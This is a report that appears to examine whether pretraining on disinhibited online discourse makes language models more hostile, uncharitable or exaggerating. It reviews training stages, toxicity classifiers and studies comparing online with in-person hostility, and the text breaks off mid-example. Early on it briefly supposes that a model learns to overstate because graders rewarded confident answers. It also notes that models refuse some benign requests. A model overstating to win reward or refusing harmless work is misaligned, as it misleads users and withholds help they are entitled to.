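# Does pretraining on disinhibited online discourse skew language model dispositions?

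## The question and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write from text written by people, much of it from the web. People who post there usually cannot see or hear their readers, and seldom have to deal with their reactions on the spot. This can loosen people's restraint and make them more hostile or more open, an effect psychologists call online disinhibition. The worry is that models pick up the habits of such writing and become quicker to insult, suspect bad motives or overstate a case than if they had learned from the same people talking in person.

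This worry combines three claims. The first is that talk online is more hostile, less charitable or more exaggerated than talk in person. The second is that this difference is present in the text developers actually use for training. The third is that the difference persists through all later training and appears in the product the public uses.

Each of these can be false even if the others are true. People who are rude online may be just as rude offline, in which case the web only makes their rudeness easier to collect. Models would still learn from rude text, but disinhibition would not be the reason. Online talk could be far harsher than speech and still make up a small share of the training text, which also includes manuals, encyclopedias, books and program code, and which developers filter. Or a model could be trained on billions of words of argument and show no sign of it once its developer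 has trained it to be a courteous assistant.

A skew in the model people use does not show that forum posts contributed to it. A model that exaggerates, for example, may have learned to do so late in training, because the people or programs that graded its answers gave higher scores to confident ones.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts a huge body of text, the corpus, into tokens, which Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), a lay explanation from the company behind the Claude models, describes as chunks often just a few characters long. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then lowers a penalty, the average over the corpus of

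−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that token is about 0.7. If the probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. The formula doesn't include kindness, fairness or truth, so when the original text continues with an insult, the penalty is low if the model predicted that insult.

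Such a corpus includes web forum conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting how a forum discussion continues means simulating the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and personality traits. A character simulated in this way is called a persona.

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Suppose it is given a forum thread in which one poster says that a bread machine makes as good a loaf as kneading by hand, and another replies that only somebody who has never tasted real bread could think so. The base model will continue the thread with whatever tends to come next in such threads, perhaps a newcomer calling the second poster a snob and an angrier reply from the second poster. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, given the same text, will more likely remark that taste and convenience are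 separate questions and offer to help write a reply.

The angry continuation is weak evidence about the base model's character because it is an accurate prediction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes that developers do not train base models to take turns or follow instructions. Even the convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model comes from later training, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026). Nastiness that the preceding text does not call for would count as evidence. A disposition here means a stable tendency, such as reading requests with suspicion, that holds across many situations.

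Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, which this report calls the finished model. Developers train the model on example conversations, then reinforce answers they judge helpful and accurate and discourage harmful ones. Users normally interact with the resulting persona, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects this persona from the characters learned in pretraining and refines it.

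The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones, so the relative size of each training stage is known. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage on long documents. These stages produce the "base" model. In post-training, the model is trained to imitate good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for answers it generates itself. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The midtraining text deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so the base model had already been trained on material meant to prepare it for use as an assistant. Comparing the base and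 finished models can therefore understate how much the developer has added to the raw web text.

Commercial models go through the same stages in the same order, but at a larger scale and with less disclosure. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text. The sources it lists include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed datasets, machine-written text and some users' chats. It does not report how much of this text consists of people arguing.

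### Hostility, uncharitable reading and exaggeration

"Disinhibited" is too loose a word to test, so it helps to split it into three skews that need different instruments.

Hostility is language that attacks, demeans or threatens a person or group. It is the easiest to count, because human raters or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can mark hostile posts, conversation transcripts or model answers. The prompt matters a good deal when testing models, as the bread thread illustrates, so a fair test starts from text that does not itself invite hostility.

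Uncharitable reading means attributing a worse motive or a weaker view to someone than their words support, even if it's done politely. Psychologists measure the part about motives as hostile attribution bias. *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated by hostile attribution bias in women?* used a questionnaire with eight short scenes, such as someone bumping your arm and making you spill your coffee. Participants rated possible motives, from wanting to burn you to plain accident, on a scale from 1 to 4, and their score was the average rating of the hostile motives. *The impact of self-control on aggressive behavior* used sixteen scenes and subtracted the total for benign readings from the total for hostile ones. Because of this subtraction, a person or language model that agrees with every explanation looks neutral on the sixteen-scene questionnaire,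 but would look suspicious on the eight-scene one.

The same approach works for models. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares the motives that models and people assign to a whistleblower (self-interest, intent to harm, duty, concern for others). The human ratings provide the baseline needed to tell whether a model is unusually suspicious. To test whether a model presents views as weaker than they are, a researcher can ask it to restate an argument and have people who hold the view judge whether the restatement is fair. Refusals of harmless requests are a cruder sign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of refusals using benign requests on sensitive topics, but a refusal may reflect caution that the developer trained in rather than how the model reads the person asking.

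Exaggeration is stating a claim, feeling or stance more strongly than the evidence or the source warrants. Measuring it requires something to hold the statement against, and the options vary:

- For claims, the evidence itself can serve. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, score sentences from the opening pages of scientific papers between 0 (well stated) and 1 (clearly overstated) by checking them against the results further in. Language models assigned the scores. Two human evaluators who rated 30 cases agreed with them fairly well, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, though 30 cases is a small check.
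- For stances, the yardstick is what the person privately thinks. *Silence and Noise* (2026) asked social media users how far their public opinions depart from their private ones. The method depends on people knowing the gap and admitting to it.
- For models, a source text works well. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had models summarise scientific texts and looked for conclusions that had grown on the way: a result about a counted group becoming a statement about everyone, a past-tense finding moving into the present, or a description turning into a recommendation. A faithful summary of an overblown original passes this test.

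Exaggeration is hardest to check in reports of feelings, since only the person who has the feelings can verify them. It is also harder to trace to online discourse than the other skews, because a model could learn to overstate as easily from press releases and scientific abstracts as from forum posts.

Personality questionnaires made for humans are an unreliable way to measure a model's dispositions, because the answers shift with the wording and format of the prompt, and a trait reported in a model's answers may not appear in its behavior. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes this criticism. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, therefore rewrote questionnaire items as some 2,300 situations in which a user asks for advice and has two possible courses of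 action. The models answer in free text, another model sorts each answer into one of the two courses, and ten people make their own choice in each situation. This method comes much closer to measuring a disposition, although the instruction to commit to one course rules out the hedged answer that an assistant might otherwise give.

### What a toxicity score measures

Large studies of hostility often rely on toxicity scores because nobody can read billions of posts. A toxicity score is an automatic classifier's estimate of how rude or abusive a text is. The best-known source of these scores is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service scores insults,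 threats, profanity and attacks on identity separately. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers have used it to measure toxicity in online debate, clean training corpora and evaluate finished models.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, normalised against an artificial collection in which half the comments are toxic. It does not measure how bad the comment is or what share of readers would object. Researchers then pick a cut-off, such as 0.7, and call everything above it toxic, often without reporting the choice. Results also depend on the version of the classifier. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. Two studies may therefore report different percentages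 of toxic text only because they used different cut-offs or versions. Old measurements will be impossible to repeat after December 31, 2026, the closing date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Sarcasm is hard for a classifier of this kind to detect because it processes a short text without the surrounding conversation, and "what a brilliant contribution" can be an insult or a compliment depending on what came before. Newer detectors that use language models still have trouble with it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which studies hostile posts in online communities about AI, reports that its detector missed 24 of 112 posts that people had marked as toxic. Ten of the missed posts used sarcasm or mild derision, and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often with the word "slop." In general AI communities, the same detector flagged too many posts, 3.1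 percent compared with the 1.8 percent that people marked. Because the direction of the error varies between communities, it can distort comparisons between them as well as the totals.

Polite contempt gets past filters for a related reason. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French benchmark, lists several forms of it, including hateful proposals presented as reasonable and benevolent, and condescending remarks that sound neutral. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation tools rely heavily on words that name groups and perform poorly when those words are absent. Perspective API and Microsoft's tool did worst on this kind of implicit hate speech.

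Dialect produces the opposite error, in which classifiers flag harmless posts. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, collect evidence that a classifier can be up to twice as likely to call a post offensive when its author writes in African American English, and that the accounts of prominent drag queens, whose mock insults are friendly, can score as more toxic than those of white nationalists. In one test, four systems correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing. People also disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that groups with a history of being targets of harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, so there may be no single correct score for a classifier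 to give.

The classifier's misses probably matter more than its false alarms for what models inherit, because a corpus can score as clean and still contain a great deal of sneering. If a developer uses the same classifier to filter the corpus and then grade the model, it misses the sneering both times, a circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The scores also barely measure the other two skews. For example, "You only believe that because your employer pays you to" is an uncharitable reading but contains no rude words.

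### Which evidence tests which claim

Testing whether communicating online makes people harsher requires a comparison with how they communicate offline. Experiments that randomly assign people to talk online or face to face provide the cleanest comparison. Surveys reach more people but rely on their memory. Counts of what people post, and of which posts spread, describe the written record that a web crawler might collect, but without an offline counterpart they cannot show that the medium made anyone harsher.

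Testing the claim about data requires checking which sites the training corpora draw on, how much of the text is argument, and what the filters removed. Researchers can do this directly with open corpora such as Olmo's, but outsiders studying closed models must rely on partial disclosures.

The claim about models is the hardest to settle, and there are several kinds of evidence. There are theoretical arguments for and against the manner of the training text carrying over into the Assistant. Continued pretraining, in which researchers train an existing model further on text such as social media posts, can show that such text is able to change a model, though the text is usually far more concentrated than in an ordinary corpus. Tests of finished models can show whether a skew exists, and observation in public use can show how models behave under real conditions, where the users' tone and the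 operator's instructions also play a part. Neither can show where a skew came from. The most direct evidence comes from pretraining models on different versions of the data, giving them the same post-training and comparing the results. Experiments that correct a model after pretraining measure how much of an inherited skew later training removes and whether it returns under unusual prompts.

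## Experiments and surveys comparing online with in-person talk

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) gives the best-known explanation of why people might behave differently online. Suler, a psychologist, wrote that some people disclose things about themselves or act out "more frequently or intensely" online than in person. According to AURA Lab's *Online disinhibition effect*, Suler relied on observations of chat rooms, email and online communities, without a controlled experiment. The theory therefore lists possible causes for others to test.

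Suler names six factors that contribute to online disinhibition and can reinforce one another. Anonymity lets people keep what they post separate from the rest of their lives, so they feel less responsible for it. Invisibility means that a writer doesn't see the reader frown or hear them sigh, even in email between friends. Asynchronicity, the delay between a message and its reply, spares the writer the reader's immediate reaction, so someone can post an angry message and leave.

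Suler's other three causes concern how people imagine the exchange. In "solipsistic introjection," readers give the other person a voice and character based partly on their own expectations. The conversation starts to feel as if it is happening inside their own heads, where people say things they would never say aloud. In "dissociative imagination," people treat online life as a game whose rules stop applying when they turn off the computer. Signs of rank such as dress and body language also disappear online, so people speak to authority figures more as they would to peers.

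The effect includes both toxic disinhibition (rude language, harsh criticism, hatred and threats) and benign disinhibition (confiding secrets and unusual acts of kindness). Suler also rejects the idea that people show their "true self" online. If someone is restrained in person and aggressive online, both are part of who they are. How much people change online also varies a great deal. The theory alone therefore doesn't predict that online text will be more hostile on balance, because disinhibition can lead strangers to confide in each other on a support forum just as it can lead to flame wars.

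### Anonymity and group norms

Psychologists had an older explanation for bad behavior by anonymous people, called deindividuation, in which a person who cannot be singled out loses self-awareness and restraint. *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* (Lapidot-Lefler and Barak, 2012) recounts the classic demonstration, a 1969 experiment in which Philip Zimbardo asked participants to give electric shocks to fellow participants. Those who wore hoods and loose smocks gave longer shocks than those who wore name tags.

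In the 1990s, Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes developed the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), in which people who cannot see each other as individuals think of themselves more as members of a group and so follow its norms more closely. Anonymity would then make hostile forums more hostile and supportive forums more supportive. Postmes, Spears and colleagues tested this in 2001 by priming small groups with a norm of either efficiency or concern for others. Groups that communicated anonymously by computer followed the primed norm, and groups whose members could identify each other did not.

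Earlier findings on anonymity and flaming, the usual term for hostile language online, conflict. According to Lapidot-Lefler and Barak's review, a 2002 experiment found more flaming in anonymous online discussion than face to face. A 2001 experiment by Karen Douglas and Craig McGarty found more flaming among people whose names or addresses were visible than among either anonymous or face-to-face participants. SIDE could help explain the conflict, since writers can benefit from being recognized when their audience shares their hostility.

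The two theories have different consequences for training data. If Suler is right, people are somewhat less restrained wherever they write without seeing their readers. SIDE implies that the choice of forums matters more, and that a developer who collects posts from a well-run hobby site may get text as civil as in-person conversation.

### Separating anonymity, invisibility and eye contact

In 1984, Sara Kiesler and colleagues had people argue over moral dilemmas through different channels, and those who communicated by computer flamed more than those who met in person. A comparison from 2000, which Lapidot-Lefler and Barak also review, found that flaming was rare in every group but more common in text than face to face or by video. The video result suggests that seeing the other person matters, but a camera also makes people easier to identify and, depending on its position, lets them make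 eye contact.

Lapidot-Lefler and Barak set out to separate the effects of anonymity, visibility and eye contact by varying each independently, which made eight combinations. They recruited 142 students, half of them women, from two Israeli academic institutions. Pairs of students who didn't know each other debated an issue over instant messaging and tried to agree on a solution. According to Moyer's *Eye Contact Quells Online Hostility*, some participants shared personal details, some saw a side view of their partner's body through a webcam, and some kept up near-constant eye contact through a close-up camera on top of the computer. Two people could therefore look into each other's eyes without knowing who the other was.

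The experimenters expected anonymity to have the strongest effect, followed by invisibility and then lack of eye contact. Of the three, only eye contact had a statistically significant effect of its own on the combined flaming measures (F = 3.02, p < .01). The effect of anonymity depended on whether partners could see each other's eyes (F = 2.09, p < .05). An F value compares the differences between conditions with the spread within them, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. As a rough indication of size, Moyer reports that participants were twice as likely to be hostile when they could not see their partner's eyes.

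The 71 conversations were split across eight combinations, leaving about nine pairs in each, too few to conclude from the null results that anonymity and invisibility have no effect. All the participants typed their messages, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved in the same room. Near-constant eye contact through a close-up camera is also unlike ordinary conversation, and people may have behaved well partly because they felt watched.

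Eye contact might restrain people for at least two reasons. Noam Lapidot-Lefler told Moyer that it helps people understand what the other person feels. Singh, Voggeser and Göritz (2021) propose instead, in *Beholden*, that it makes breaking a social norm more embarrassing, and they tested this by having 60 participants read insults to an experimenter. Seeing the other person may not help everyone, though. Swaab (2008) argues that its effect on negotiations depends on how the people involved interpret it, and differs between men and women.

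If eye contact is the main restraint, requiring real names would do little to make forums more civil, because posters still can't see each other's eyes. Nearly all written discussion also lacks eye contact, including letters and newspaper columns, which aren't generally considered disinhibited, so its absence cannot be enough by itself to cause disinhibition. People writing letters and columns have other restraints, such as editors, time to think and reputations to protect.

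### The same people online and offline

Laboratory experiments assign people a partner and a topic, but surveys can cover how people choose whether, where and with whom to argue in ordinary life. The most thorough comparison is *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021), which reports eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark. Bor and Petersen chose these countries because American politics is polarized and distrustful, while Danish politics is neither.

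Their starting point is what they call the hostility gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans rated the negativity of online political discussions at 0.57 and of offline ones at 0.38. Danes rated them at 0.65 and 0.34. A popular explanation is the mismatch hypothesis, which says that human psychology suits face-to-face contact and works badly without it. Bor and Petersen separate three versions:

- Change: being online makes people more hostile than they would otherwise be.
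- Selection: online discussion attracts people who are already hostile, because aggression costs them less there.
- Perception: people see more hostility in a message because they receive it online.

They contrast all of these with the connectivity hypothesis, according to which the same people are hostile online and in person, and online discussion only makes their hostility visible to more people.

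To test for change, Bor and Petersen asked people how often they had behaved in certain ways in political discussions, with separate questions for online and face-to-face discussions. The items included making comments that others could take as offensive, threatening or harassing. Bor and Petersen converted the answers, which ran from "never" to "several times a day," to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages from their appendix, along with how often people said they talked about politics at all.

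| Sample | Own hostility online | Own hostility face to face | Political talk online | Political talk face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Study 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Denmark, Study 2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| United States, Study 3 | 0.13 | 0.16 | not asked | not asked |
| United States, Study 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

People reported no more hostility online than offline in any of the four samples. The same people tended to be hostile in both places. In Study 4, the correlation between a person's online and offline hostility was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. To check that people weren't just repeating their earlier answers, Bor and Petersen randomized the order of the questions in Studies 3 and 4 and compared only the answers each person gave first. In those first answers, online hostility was slightly lower than offline hostility in Study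 3 and about the same in Study 4.

In the first three studies, the online list included two extra items, about having content flagged or getting banned. These experiences are probably rarer than making an offensive comment, so averaging them in could have lowered the online score. Study 4 asked the same eight questions about both settings, from making fun of opponents to threatening them, and the averages were still equal.

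In Studies 1 and 2, people talked about politics less often online than face to face but reported about as much hostility (last two columns of the table), so any one online discussion may have been more likely to turn hostile. The answer scale isn't proportional, so dividing one column by the other wouldn't give a proper rate, and the pattern disappears in Study 4. But the rate is the relevant measure for a language model, because a model learns from the share of text that is hostile, regardless of how many insults each person produces in a month. Bor and Petersen examined hostility relative to the amount of talk only for online discussions, so they didn't settle whether the rate differs face to face.

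### Status seekers and who gets seen

Bor and Petersen identify hostile people by their status-driven risk taking, a willingness to accept great danger in return for wealth or standing. The questionnaire includes an item on whether the person would enjoy being famous and powerful even at a high risk of assassination. People who scored higher were more hostile, and the association was about as strong offline as online. The coefficient was 0.29 in both settings in Study 1, and 0.52 offline and 0.51 online in Study 4.

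If people were hostile online because the medium made them lose control, trouble controlling emotions should predict hostility better online than offline. Bor and Petersen tested this with a separate questionnaire on emotion regulation, and its scores predicted hostility about equally well in both settings.

They found limited evidence for selection, and in an unexpected form. Status-driven people liked to talk about politics everywhere, with no preference for doing so online. But in Studies 1 and 2, more peaceful people talked about politics less online than offline. As a result, the chance that an American's partner in a political discussion scored above the median for status drive was 52 percent face to face and 59 percent online. In Denmark the figures were 56 and 62 percent. Study 4 did not replicate the difference. If the difference is real, the web would over-represent hostile people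 even if nobody behaved differently online, because more peaceful people would write less of it.

Study 8 tested whether online hostility is simply more visible. People reported witnessing more attacks online than offline, and the gap was largest for attacks on strangers. In Denmark, the gap was 0.21 for attacks on strangers, 0.07 for attacks on friends and 0.04 for attacks on respondents themselves. The gaps in the United States were smaller, at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. This fits the connectivity hypothesis, since people rarely overhear strangers insulting each other in person but can often see them do it online.

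A web crawler can collect public arguments but not private, in-person conversations. A model trained on public posts could therefore learn more hostility than it would from all human conversation, even if the connectivity hypothesis is right.

### What people cannot report about themselves

Most of this evidence depends on people's own accounts of their behavior. Bor and Petersen note that a bias affecting online and offline answers equally would not distort the comparison. If people insult others equally often in both settings and admit to half of the insults in each, the reported rates will still be equal. A bias that differs between the settings would distort the comparison. People may forget a remark at dinner sooner than a post that stays on the screen. They may also fail to recall an online comment as hostile because it was mild for the forum, even if it would count as vicious in person.

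Study 5 tested the second possibility by asking 1,317 Americans to imagine someone making a hostile political comment at a dinner party, a town hall meeting, a private group chat or a public internet forum. They rated the comment slightly less inappropriate online, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference that small is unlikely to hide a large increase in hostility. However, the study used only four comments, all written by Bor and Petersen, and people may be more tolerant of what they write themselves.

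Study 6 compared the self-reports with behavior. About 1,900 participants wrote a comment in reply to a Facebook post, and other people rated how hostile it was. Participants who had reported more hostility in the survey wrote more hostile comments, though the association was modest. Study 7 had 1,640 people try to match the tone of a post in their reply. On average, their comments were 11 percentage points less hostile than the post, and status-driven people were no more likely than others to exceed its hostility. This suggests that status-driven people can control their tone when asked and that their hostility is at least partly deliberate. Neither study included in-person conversation, so the evidence on offline hostility still relies on participants' memories.

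In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) extended their comparison to 30 countries, surveying 15,202 people. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline. They also scored higher on status seeking. Dolan (2026) reports in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* that the team used a virtual dice game to test whether people lie to look good, and that the results suggested participants answered honestly about hostile acts. The game can't detect rudeness that people never noticed in themselves.

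The strong correlation across 30 countries shows that people who are more hostile online also tend to be more hostile in person, but it can't show whether going online makes people more hostile. If everybody became twice as hostile online, the correlation would be just as strong. Testing for such a shift requires comparing average levels of hostility, and the best comparison is still the one from the 2021 surveys.

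Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen (2024), in *The offline roots of online hostility*, measured hostility in Danish users' tweets instead of relying on self-reports, and linked the users to government records. Hostility on Twitter correlated with records from childhood and adult life. According to PsyPost's *Hostile tweets linked to upbringing and legal troubles*, official records miss many things that could matter, such as personality traits that never lead to a criminal record. The study supports the view that stable differences between people matter, but it didn't measure how the same users talk in person.

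Averages over the whole internet may also hide large differences between sites. Bor and Petersen cite work from 2015 that found more hostility in anonymous forums than in ones that identify their users. They also cite a 2019 study by Nathan Matias, in which announcing a community's rules improved the behavior of established users and encouraged more civil people to join. That fits SIDE well and suggests that whether "online" talk is worse may be too broad a question.

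### Reading opponents in text and hearing them speak

People may read each other less charitably online even if they write no more harshly than they speak in person. Text lacks the pauses, pitch and emphasis that help a listener work out what a speaker means.

In 2005, Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues tested how well people convey tone by email. Participants sent a partner sarcastic and serious statements, by email or as a voice recording, and the partner guessed which were which. Senders expected their partners to be right about 78 percent of the time in both cases. Listeners were right about 73 percent of the time, but email readers were right only about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Writers evidently hear their intended tone as they type and forget that the reader can't hear it.

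Writers have since found some ways around this. In work covered by the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, Dominic Thompson and Ruth Filik found that emoticons may mark sarcasm more efficiently than extra words do. Misreading tone is also different from reading uncharitably, since a reader who takes a sarcastic insult for a compliment has erred in the writer's favor. Email would make people less charitable only if they erred more often toward the worse reading.

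People interpret ambiguous information according to what they already expect. Epley and Kruger (2005) give the example of an aggressive tackle in American football. Spectators may see it as unnecessary roughness if the player wears the black uniform of the Oakland Raiders, but as a fair hit if he wears the aqua of the Miami Dolphins. Similarly, a reader who already distrusts the other side would probably choose the less charitable reading of an ambiguous sentence.

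Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, ran four experiments on how people judge opponents. In the first, they filmed six people explaining their views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Nearly 300 others watched the video, heard only the sound or read a transcript, and rated the speaker from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more) on traits such as being rational, refined and self-restrained. Because the words were the same in each version, any difference must have come from the medium.

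Among people who disagreed with the speaker, those who heard the recording gave an average rating of 0.63, and those who read the transcript gave 0.06. The standardized difference was 0.55, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Adding the picture raised the rating to 0.82, which was not significantly higher than with sound alone. Listeners also rated opponents as warmer and more open-minded than readers did, but that effect was smaller.

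Transcribed speech can look clumsy, so the second experiment added statements that the speakers had typed themselves. During the 2016 American primaries, eight voters explained their choice of candidate to about 600 people. Participants who disagreed with the voters rated them at 0.71 in the two versions with a voice and 0.19 in the two text versions. They also found the voters somewhat more persuasive when they heard them, at 2.49 against 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6. The third experiment, on the weekend before the general election, produced a similar pattern. Participants rated opponents at 0.45 in audio, 0.07 in transcript and 0.15 in the opponents' own writing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It* reports that the fourth experiment compared natural speech with an artificial "mindless" voice, and that the results pointed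 to variation in intonation and pauses as part of the explanation.

Schroeder and colleagues describe readers as "dehumanizing" their opponents, which is a strong word for ratings near zero. Such a rating means that readers considered the opponent about as rational and refined as the average person. Hearing the opponent's voice raised the rating. In the second and third experiments, people who agreed with a speaker also tended to give higher ratings when they heard the speaker than when they read a transcript. Readers seem to miss some of any speaker's thoughtfulness, and this may hurt opponents more because readers give them less credit to begin with.

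The experiments measured how capable a person seemed, which is close to seeing an opponent's view as weaker than it is, but they didn't measure whether readers suspected bad motives. A 2007 study of working teams by Catherine Cramton and colleagues, described by Lapidot-Lefler and Barak, comes closer to measuring that. Team members who worked apart were more inclined than those in the same place to explain a colleague's behavior by character rather than circumstances. They might, for example, blame a missed deadline on laziness rather than a bad week.

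Two results from Bor and Petersen are weak evidence against this. In Study 5, people found a hostile comment no more offensive in an imagined online setting than in an imagined offline one (the difference was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1). But participants read the comment as text in both cases, so they heard no voice even in the offline setting. Bor and Petersen also asked people how draining and hard to resolve their own political conflicts were, and people rated online conflicts no worse than offline ones. In the American survey, however, the internal consistency of this scale was only about 0.25, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The Danish version was more consistent, at 0.62 to 0.67, and Danish respondents rated offline conflicts as slightly worse.

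A model learns only from what people write, and a reader can privately think an opponent stupid and still answer politely. Schroeder and colleagues collected ratings but no replies, so they could not tell whether a lower opinion of the writer leads to uncharitable text.

### Hostility, charity and exaggeration compared

In experiments, typed conversation without eye contact is ruder than talk in person, while in surveys people are no ruder online. These results can both be true, because strangers had to argue in the experiments, whereas people in ordinary life can leave or avoid an argument, and much of what they write goes to people they know. The firmest finding is that the same people tend to be hostile in both settings. The medium may still modestly increase hostility, particularly the rate per discussion, and neither the small laboratory samples nor the self-reports can exclude this.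 A good test would record the same people discussing the same subjects in person and online, at times they choose, and have raters judge the words without knowing which setting they came from.

On uncharitable reading, there is fairly good evidence that text makes opponents seem less thoughtful. Schroeder and colleagues found this effect repeatedly, with different topics and speakers, although each experiment used ten speakers or fewer, who were calmly trying to make themselves understood. The evidence that text makes people suspect worse motives is much weaker.

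None of these experiments or surveys measured exaggeration. Suler's remark about intensity comes closest, but a person who expresses a feeling more intensely online may be reporting it more accurately than they would dare to in person. The material for a test is easy to collect. In their second experiment, Schroeder and colleagues had eight voters both speak and write about their candidate, and the spoken versions averaged 252 words and the written ones 203. Raters could compare how strongly each person stated the same claims in speech and in writing, and check the claims against the facts. Until someone does this with ordinary posts and conversations, the belief that people exaggerate more online than in person is based on impressions.

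## What people post online and what spreads

A language model learns from posts, so someone who writes a thousand comments can influence it far more than someone who writes one, and people who only read have no influence. Even if people are no more hostile online than in person, as the surveys suggest, the text they post may make them seem more hostile than they are.

### Toxic comments across platforms and decades

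Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) collected about 500 million comments from eight platforms for *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*. The oldest are from 1989 and Usenet, a system of discussion groups that predates the web. The researchers scored every comment with the Perspective API classifier and counted those above 0.6 as toxic. Their main analyses gave similar results with another cut-off and two other classifiers. About three quarters of the comments come from Facebook news pages, so separate rates for each platform are more informative than a single average.

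| Platform | Period | Moderation | Toxic comments, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | Varies by group, hard to enforce | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | Strict | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | Strict | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | Detailed rules, uneven enforcement | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | Few restrictions | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | Few restrictions | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | Few restrictions | 2–12% |
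| Reddit | 2018–2022 | Mostly volunteer moderators | 1–9% |

In 20 of the 25 collections, fewer than one comment in ten was toxic. Even these rates probably overstate how toxic online writing is overall, because Avalle and colleagues mostly chose contentious subjects such as politics, vaccines and conspiracy theories, and didn't sample recipe sites or programming forums. In Reddit's science community, only 1 percent of comments were toxic. MediaCat's *Study* describes an analysis of more than 20 million posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, from the weeks around the 2024 American presidential election. Even then, only about 6 percent were toxic and just under a quarter contained political language. A post rated non-toxic can still be contemptuous or overblown, but much of what people write online is harmless or useful.

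Toxicity rates have not clearly grown over time. Usenet in the 1990s and early 2000s was about as toxic as Twitter in the 2010s. But these are different platforms with different users, and a modern classifier may miss insults that have gone out of use.

Moderation seems to matter, since the highest rates come from Voat and Gab, which had few restrictions. But Voat was known as a "free-speech" alternative to Reddit, so it may have attracted people who were already more hostile. Rates in Reddit communities ranged from 1 to 9 percent under the same site-wide rules, which fits the idea that people follow the norms of the group they are writing in.

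Longer conversations were more toxic on almost every platform, but toxicity stayed roughly level throughout a long conversation. Some subjects seem to provoke both long threads and rude comments. Avalle and colleagues estimated some users' politics from the news outlets they liked, and in those data the participants in longer threads had more widely differing views. Because long threads also contain more comments, a corpus that includes every comment will be more toxic than the typical thread.

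### How prolific posters change the picture

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,090 Americans across three studies what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment during an 18-month period. The average guess was about 43 percent, but the actual share was 3.1 percent. The participants understood what counted as severely toxic. One group saw 20 real comments and was good at picking out the ones a classifier had marked as severely toxic.

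The 3.1 percent figure uses a strict cut-off of 0.9. The share rises to 13.9 percent at 0.8 and 29.4 percent at 0.6. Using a broader measure of toxicity, Avalle and colleagues found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment, but only between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 users were extremely toxic.

The 3.1 percent of accounts also wrote 33 percent of all Reddit comments, toxic or not, so on average each wrote about 16 times as much as other accounts. Anyone who writes more has more chances to post something severely toxic, so this doesn't prove that prolific people are nastier. If every comment, whoever wrote it, had, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being severely toxic, a person who wrote 10 comments would have a 0.1 percent chance of ever posting one, and a person who wrote 5,000 would have a 39 percent chance. To find out whether prolific people are more hostile, researchers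 need to compare the share of each person's comments that is hostile.

The distinction matters for training data. In a larger invented example, a forum has 1,000 members, 30 of whom post often and are hostile.

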